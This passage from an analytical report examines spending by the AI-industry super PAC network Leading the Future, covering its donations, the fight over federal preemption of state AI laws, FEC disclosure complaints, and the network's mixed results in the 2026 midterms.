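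| Chris Gober | R, Texas 10th | $748,000 | Not in the House | None |
| Dan Koh | D, Massachusetts 6th | $705,000 | Not in the House | None |
| Clay Fuller | R, Georgia 14th | $687,000 | Not in the House | None |
| Rob Menendez | D, New Jersey 8th | $638,000 | Energy and Commerce | Against |

Seven of the candidates are Democrats and seven are Republicans. About two-thirds of the money went to candidates who had no vote on the moratorium because they were not in the House in May 2025. Evidence of their views on preemption has to come from campaign promises, which tend to be vague. For example, NOTUS quotes a pledge on Gober's website to "protect American innovation from China’s economic espionage" and to support investment in AI infrastructure, neither of which has much to do with who regulates AI.

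#### Why the budget vote is a poor measure

The other five voted exactly along party lines. All 212 House Democrats voted against the budget bill, and all but two of the 217 Republicans who voted yes or no supported it. Anyone who knew a member's party could have predicted the vote without knowing the member's views on AI. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and changes to Medicaid.

Leading the Future spent over $2.6 million supporting Torres, Morelle and Menendez, three Democrats who voted against the Republican budget that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. They were probably opposing the budget as a whole and had not yet had to decide about a separate preemption bill. The network's support shows that it did not hold the vote against them. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium doesn't help distinguish supporters of preemption from opponents either, because almost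 every senator voted the same way.

#### Energy and Commerce

Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act, had 54 members at the start of this Congress, or 12% of the House. Of the five sitting House members in the table, only Menendez is on the committee.

Including smaller sums gives a larger sample. The network spent at least $250,000 in the primaries on each of 15 people who had been in the House since January 2025, some of whom were running for the Senate. Three of the 15 sat on Energy and Commerce: Menendez, Yvette Clarke of New York and Jay Obernolte of California. That is 20%, somewhat above the committee's share of the House, but a random selection of 15 House members would include three or more from the committee over a quarter of the time. The difference is too small to show that the network was targeting the committee.

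The network spent about $259,000 to support Obernolte, the lead Republican sponsor of both House preemption bills in 2026. That is less than a fifth of what it spent on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary. It has also endorsed Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The network has therefore helped at least two of that bill's six sponsors, but it has not concentrated its money on them.

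That may be because money buys more in some races than in others. An incumbent with a weak challenger needs little help, while a newcomer in a crowded primary may remember who paid for the ads. A relevant committee seat also matters less under the Fairshake method, which aims for a friendly majority in floor votes. The pattern fits an effort to build general goodwill better than an effort to buy votes for a particular bill, though that goodwill would also help a preemption bill.

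The network was even more cautious in the general election. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, it had spent $7.4 million on those races by October 26, with only 31% going to competitive ones. That is about $2.3 million, which matches PaidForPolitics' figure for Darline Graham alone. The network's most recent reports showed $34 million in cash. Spending on safe seats rarely changes who wins, but it introduces the donors to people who will be voting on AI bills the following year.

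### Spending dates and the federal fights

The timing of the money offers another test. If preemption were driving it, large payments and endorsements might cluster around the fights in Washington.

| Date | What the network did | What was happening in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| August 22 and September 12, 2025 | Received $50 million from its four main donors | The Senate had removed the moratorium on July 1 |
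| November 17, 2025 | Named Bores as its first target | Republicans wanted to add preemption to the defense bill |
| November 24, 2025 | Launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI law | The defense bill effort continued until December 2 |
| December 15, 2025 | Sent American Mission its first $5 million | Trump had signed his order against state AI laws four days earlier |
| February 11, 2026 | Received $25 million more from Andreessen and Horowitz | The White House was preparing its March framework |
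| May 8, 2026 | Endorsed Torres, Menendez and Val Hoyle | House sponsors released a preemption draft four weeks later |
| June 2026 | Spent most of its money against Bores | Critics were attacking the House draft |

Only the November campaign clearly follows the legislative calendar. Its ads promoted a federal law while Republicans were looking for the votes to pass one. No federal election was near, so the timing would have made little sense for any other purpose.

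The election calendar explains most of the other dates at least as well. American Mission made its first independent expenditures in December, soon after the transfer and ahead of the Texas primaries in March. The May endorsements came shortly before those Democrats' primaries. The attacks on Bores came in June because New Yorkers were about to vote, and would have come then even if Congress had been in recess.

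A payment can also easily coincide with federal action by chance. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Congress or the White House took some step on preemption every few months, so almost any payment would fall within weeks of one.

Even a perfect match would not show the direction of influence. Donors may support a candidate who already agrees with them, in which case the money helps a supporter of preemption win but changes nobody's mind. The candidate may adopt the donors' position in the hope of support. Or both may be responding to the same event, such as Trump's call for a single federal standard. Better evidence of influence would be a member of Congress who opposed preemption, received help, and then changed position without another obvious reason, or a bill that used wording the network supplied. The filings contain no such evidence and would not be expected to, because they record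 who paid whom, when, and for what stated purpose.

The donors also have interests in Congress besides preemption. Andreessen Horowitz invests in cryptocurrency and defense companies as well as AI, and OpenAI depends on data centers, electricity and chips. A legislator grateful for the network's help could help the donors on any of these issues without voting on a preemption bill.

### Payments through two new companies

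In a complaint signed on May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission were unlawfully hiding which firms they paid. Federal law requires a political committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its $6.7 million in spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4% of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

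Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients for them outside the network. The super PACs reported paying the two companies for polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, which campaigns usually buy from different specialists. They even reported paying the companies for banking and payment processing fees.

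In a 1983 case about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee could report its payment to a media firm without naming the firm's subcontractors if the firm was truly separate, negotiated at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail those tests. It also cites a Louisiana Senate candidate who hid his use of a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke by paying it through his media firm in 1996. The FEC treated that as a knowing violation.

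The legal case is less certain than the circumstances suggest. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the first company was merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center disputes that reading and has challenged it in court. The current complaint also doesn't identify who owns or runs the two companies. Its evidence that they belong to the network is circumstantial, although their shared registration date is unlikely to be a coincidence.

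In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid being seen working against AI regulation or for a network that supports both parties. Either motive would be more embarrassing than sinister. The vendors' names still matter because a super PAC can illegally coordinate with a candidate through a consultant who works for both, and nobody can check for that without knowing who the consultants are.

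The allegation concerns who receives the network's money, not who gives it. The sums have grown considerably since May. By late October, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal.

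The FEC has not been able to rule on the matter. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. NOTUS reported in May that the agency had gone more than a year without four commissioners and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. It still lacked a quorum in the last week of October, days before the election.

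## Election results and public opinion

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November 2026 general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a contested race was $4.8 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, so a preemption bill will need more Democratic votes from January 2027.

### The contested races

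*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED for the $10 million figure and for the finding that the network had just over $20 million left. A shortage of money evidently did not keep the network out of close races.

The Fortune article *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers the most competitive races. The table lists the network's candidates in those races and adds Jay Feely, whose Arizona contest was still undecided the morning after the vote. The sums cover the whole election cycle, including primaries.

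| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona 1st | $616,000 | Too close to call on November 4 |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 | Conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
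| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

Published totals for the AI money supporting Graham differ. Molly White, who runs the newsletter Citation Needed and its spending tracker, put the total at nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Sataua's figure of $4.8 million also comes from White's tracker, so the two may differ only because White and Sataua checked it at different times. PaidForPolitics counted $2.3 million from American Mission. Subtracting that from Sataua's figure leaves about $2.5 million from Building the Future, the super PAC that the network's nonprofit announced in August alongside its data center campaign.

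Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes ads that portrayed Graham as more interested in promoting a data center for the president than in lowering the cost of living. About half of the network's money for Graham came from a committee that promotes data centers, the issue Andrews was using against her.

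Of the four candidates whose results are known, the three Republicans lost and the Democrat won, in a year when Democrats did well across the country. The AI money may have hurt the Republicans, but party alone could explain all four results.

The network also had not set out to contest swing seats. Fox News described the Montana district as reliably Republican when the network entered Flint's primary. White dates the network's support for Buckhout to her primary, and its support for Graham began before her primary runoff. The network was mostly betting on who would win the Republican nomination, and those bets turned out badly when the general election was closer than usual.

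Buckhout's case shows how help in a primary can be used against a candidate later. After she won the nomination, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, according to White, and Democrats ran an ad attacking her for her AI super PAC support. She lost by a little over three points. The ad may have moved some votes, but its effect can't be separated from the national swing.

In Florida, the two AI networks departed from the usual party lines, so voters could not tell from party labels which candidate the pro-regulation money supported. Public First's Republican committee, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, Moskowitz's Republican challenger. That was more than three times what Think Big spent supporting Moskowitz.

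### Why a win rate misleads

A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White objects that a group could have a perfect record without changing any results if it backed only candidates who were certain to win. White's own count separates the favorites from the other candidates.

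| Fairshake's races | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both groups | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White's totals differ slightly from the spokesman's. Favorites made up 80% of these races, so Fairshake would still have had an 80% win rate if it had lost every competitive race. If it had won half of the competitive races by chance, or about nine, its overall rate would have been 90%. The actual rate was 91%, which is almost no evidence of whether the money worked. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side, so its record looks much worse when measured in dollars.

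White's tracker counts a November race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party (White, *Election results*). Citation Needed's *Elections* dates the ratings to October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House. Because the ratings are this late, if a super PAC's early advertising turned a close race into a likely win, the tracker would count the result as a win by a favorite. This could explain a few of Fairshake's 74 easy wins but is unlikely to explain most of them, since White describes relatively small sums spread over races whose outcome was never in doubt.

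For Leading the Future, the same calculation has to use dollars. PaidForPolitics counts $6.8 million that Think Big and American Mission spent on general election races with a known winner. About $4.7 million of that, or 69%, supported the winner. A week before the vote, the same share of the network's general election money had gone to uncompetitive seats. The two figures would match if nearly all the network's spending in safe seats had supported winners and nearly all its spending elsewhere had supported losers.

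The PaidForPolitics tally leaves out Building the Future. Adding that group's roughly $2.5 million for Graham brings the total to $9.3 million, close to WIRED's figure, and lowers the share spent on the winning side to about half. Almost all of the rest went to Graham. The network's record is near-perfect without that one Senate race and poor with it, so the spending totals are too little evidence to judge its methods. The network won one of the four contested seats with a known result.

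Some of the harsher figures cover a much wider group than Leading the Future. By White's November 4 count, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of twelve competitive races, with $74.7 million spent on losing candidates. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. Only the South Carolina and North Carolina races involved Leading the Future. Several of the others involved Public First or Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

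The network did better in primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed (89%) had won theirs, according to a CNBC article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished. Like Fairshake's number, this is weak evidence of influence because some of those candidates were already ahead. Fox News noted that President Trump had endorsed Flint and another of the network's candidates, Chris McGowan of Iowa, before the network pledged money to them. But in a safe seat, the primary is often the only real contest, and voters can't use party labels to choose among candidates from the same party. Outside money probably has its best chance of affecting the outcome in such a primary, but the November results don't test that.

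### What each side made of the results

Unlike Fairshake, which advertised its win rate, Leading the Future is not known to have published any account of its November results. It also said little in June, after Alex Bores lost the primary in which the group had spent most heavily. Asked about that result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

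Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Leading the Future stayed silent because it knew it had not caused the loss. Calvin was an opponent of Leading the Future. A simpler explanation is that celebrating the result would have invited awkward questions, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers.

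Stan reports that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's network spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. But Singer lost in Florida, and so did Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican whose primary campaign had received $960,000 from the network. Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, so if the defeats are evidence against a network's policies, they are partly evidence against Public First's too.

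In October, before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Altman could only have been judging the primaries and the public mood, and his remark did not specify what the money was supposed to achieve. A donor who wanted to make AI more popular would have had good reason to be disappointed by October, but one who wanted grateful members of Congress could not yet have known whether the spending had worked.

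The network's caution that autumn has at least two explanations. Sledge found that the two main AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how much the public had soured on AI. This explanation is plausible, and Andrews's campaign against Graham shows the risk to a candidate who took the groups' help. Another explanation is that a group hoping for votes from both parties had little to gain from helping to decide which of them would control Congress, and sitting out the closest races left it with fewer enemies in the new majority.

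### Data centers dominate the evidence on public opinion

In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Votes on local projects are better evidence than most polls because the result would affect the voters directly. But these votes concern land, water and electricity bills more than the behavior of AI models.

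Campaign advertising supports the same conclusion. Shortly before the vote, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies had run ads about holding technology companies accountable, at a cost of up to $60 million by some estimates. It had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in presenting it as effective. But its argument is reasonable, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, and more than a hundred campaigns are unlikely to have chosen the same theme by accident.

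Many of the ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Others were about children's safety, the dangers of AI, or the use of AI to deny health coverage. The themes that Tech Oversight highlights do not include whether Congress should override state AI laws.

Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and compared the scores with the election results. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters. That would link their losses to their views on AI only if boosters were less common among the House Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also found that the two parties' average scores were close on regulation and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters could therefore have punished Republicans for supporting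 data centers without expressing any view on who should regulate AI.

None of this, including Gallup's question about local construction, measures opinion on preemption. A poll on preemption would need to cover whether Congress or the states should write AI rules, and what should happen to the state laws already in force. The wording would matter a great deal. Two hypothetical questions, "Should there be one national standard for AI safety?" and "Should Congress stop your state from enforcing its AI safety law?", could describe the same bill, yet a majority might well say yes to the first and no to the second. A useful poll would put the trade-off in one question, offering a choice between a federal rule that states could strengthen and one that they could not.

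Two Utah primaries in June offer slightly more direct evidence of voters' views. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his state Senate primary after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure and criticizing AI super PACs during his campaign. Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defending the bill against a president of their own party, although one local race can't show that his stance helped him. The other result ran against national opinion on data centers. Representative Blake Moore defeated a challenger who had tried to make a large data center project in the state a central issue. Moore had declined to oppose the project and asked that local communities have a say over water.

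### What Democratic control changes

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats win key races. The Democratic majorities matter for preemption even if no voter was thinking about it, because they change how many votes a bill needs and who decides whether it gets a vote.

| | Congress ending January 3, 2027 | Congress beginning January 2027 |
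|---|---|---|
| Party that sets the agenda in both chambers | Republican | Democratic |
| Republican seats in the Senate | 53 | At most 49 |
| Votes from outside the party that Republicans need to reach 60 | At least 7 | At least 11 |
| Preemption through a budget bill, by simple majority | Possible with Republican votes alone | Impossible without Democrats |

Democratic control of the Senate means that Republicans have at most 49 seats, because Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie in their favor.

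The loss in the last row may be the greatest for supporters of preemption, since they got the ten-year moratorium through the House in a budget bill, and Democrats will write the budget bills from January. A moratorium without federal rules would need substantial Democratic support, and Ted Lieu's account of his colleagues' views suggests that it would get almost none.

Control of the agenda matters as much as the number of votes. Steve Scalise, who called preemption the foundation of any AI bill, will no longer decide what reaches the House floor, and Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. House Republicans could try to force a vote with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. They would need signatures from some Democrats, which is possible on a bill with real support in both parties, but party leaders treat signing against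 their wishes as disloyal.

Democrats can't pass whatever they want either, since Senate Republicans can filibuster and Trump can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The most likely outcomes after January are therefore a bargain in which Democrats accept a limited ceiling on state laws in return for strict federal duties, or no federal law, which would leave state laws in place.

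Investors seem to have expected tougher treatment. Smith reports that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election and links the fall to the new Congress. The fall doesn't show whether investors feared state AI laws or the loss of data centers, and losing data centers would cost chipmakers such as Nvidia far more.

The change of control makes Leading the Future's spending on Democrats look more useful than it did in the summer. Think Big spent $8.2 million attacking Bores and $11.5 million supporting Democrats, for a total of $19.7 million, while American Mission spent $16.3 million on Republicans. Ritchie Torres, one of the largest beneficiaries, easily held his New York seat and will sit in the majority, as will Moskowitz. They can raise the network's concerns with the colleagues who decide which bills get a vote. Neither is known to have promised to vote for preemption,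 and Democratic leaders have little reason to give Trump something he wants without getting a great deal in return.

### The network since the election

The network had not announced a plan for the new Congress by early December. In June, a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate the way it had attacked Bores, according to a news report on Encode AI's site. That is consistent with the general election, in which the network's super PACs attacked no one, by PaidForPolitics' count. Giving up such attacks would mean abandoning part of the Fairshake method.

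Leading the Future's super PACs have $20 million left, enough to pay for two more general elections like the last one. The nonprofit Build American AI has more. It said in late summer that its $50 million was for campaigns in favor of data centers (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*).

If that is still the plan, the network will spend far more on local approval for data centers than its super PACs have left for candidates who might vote on preemption. This makes commercial sense, because a company that can't build data centers loses more than one that has to file safety reports in three states. But the spending also puts the network on the least popular side of the AI debate. It will need help with permits and power lines from governors and state legislators, often the ones whose AI laws it wants Congress to override.
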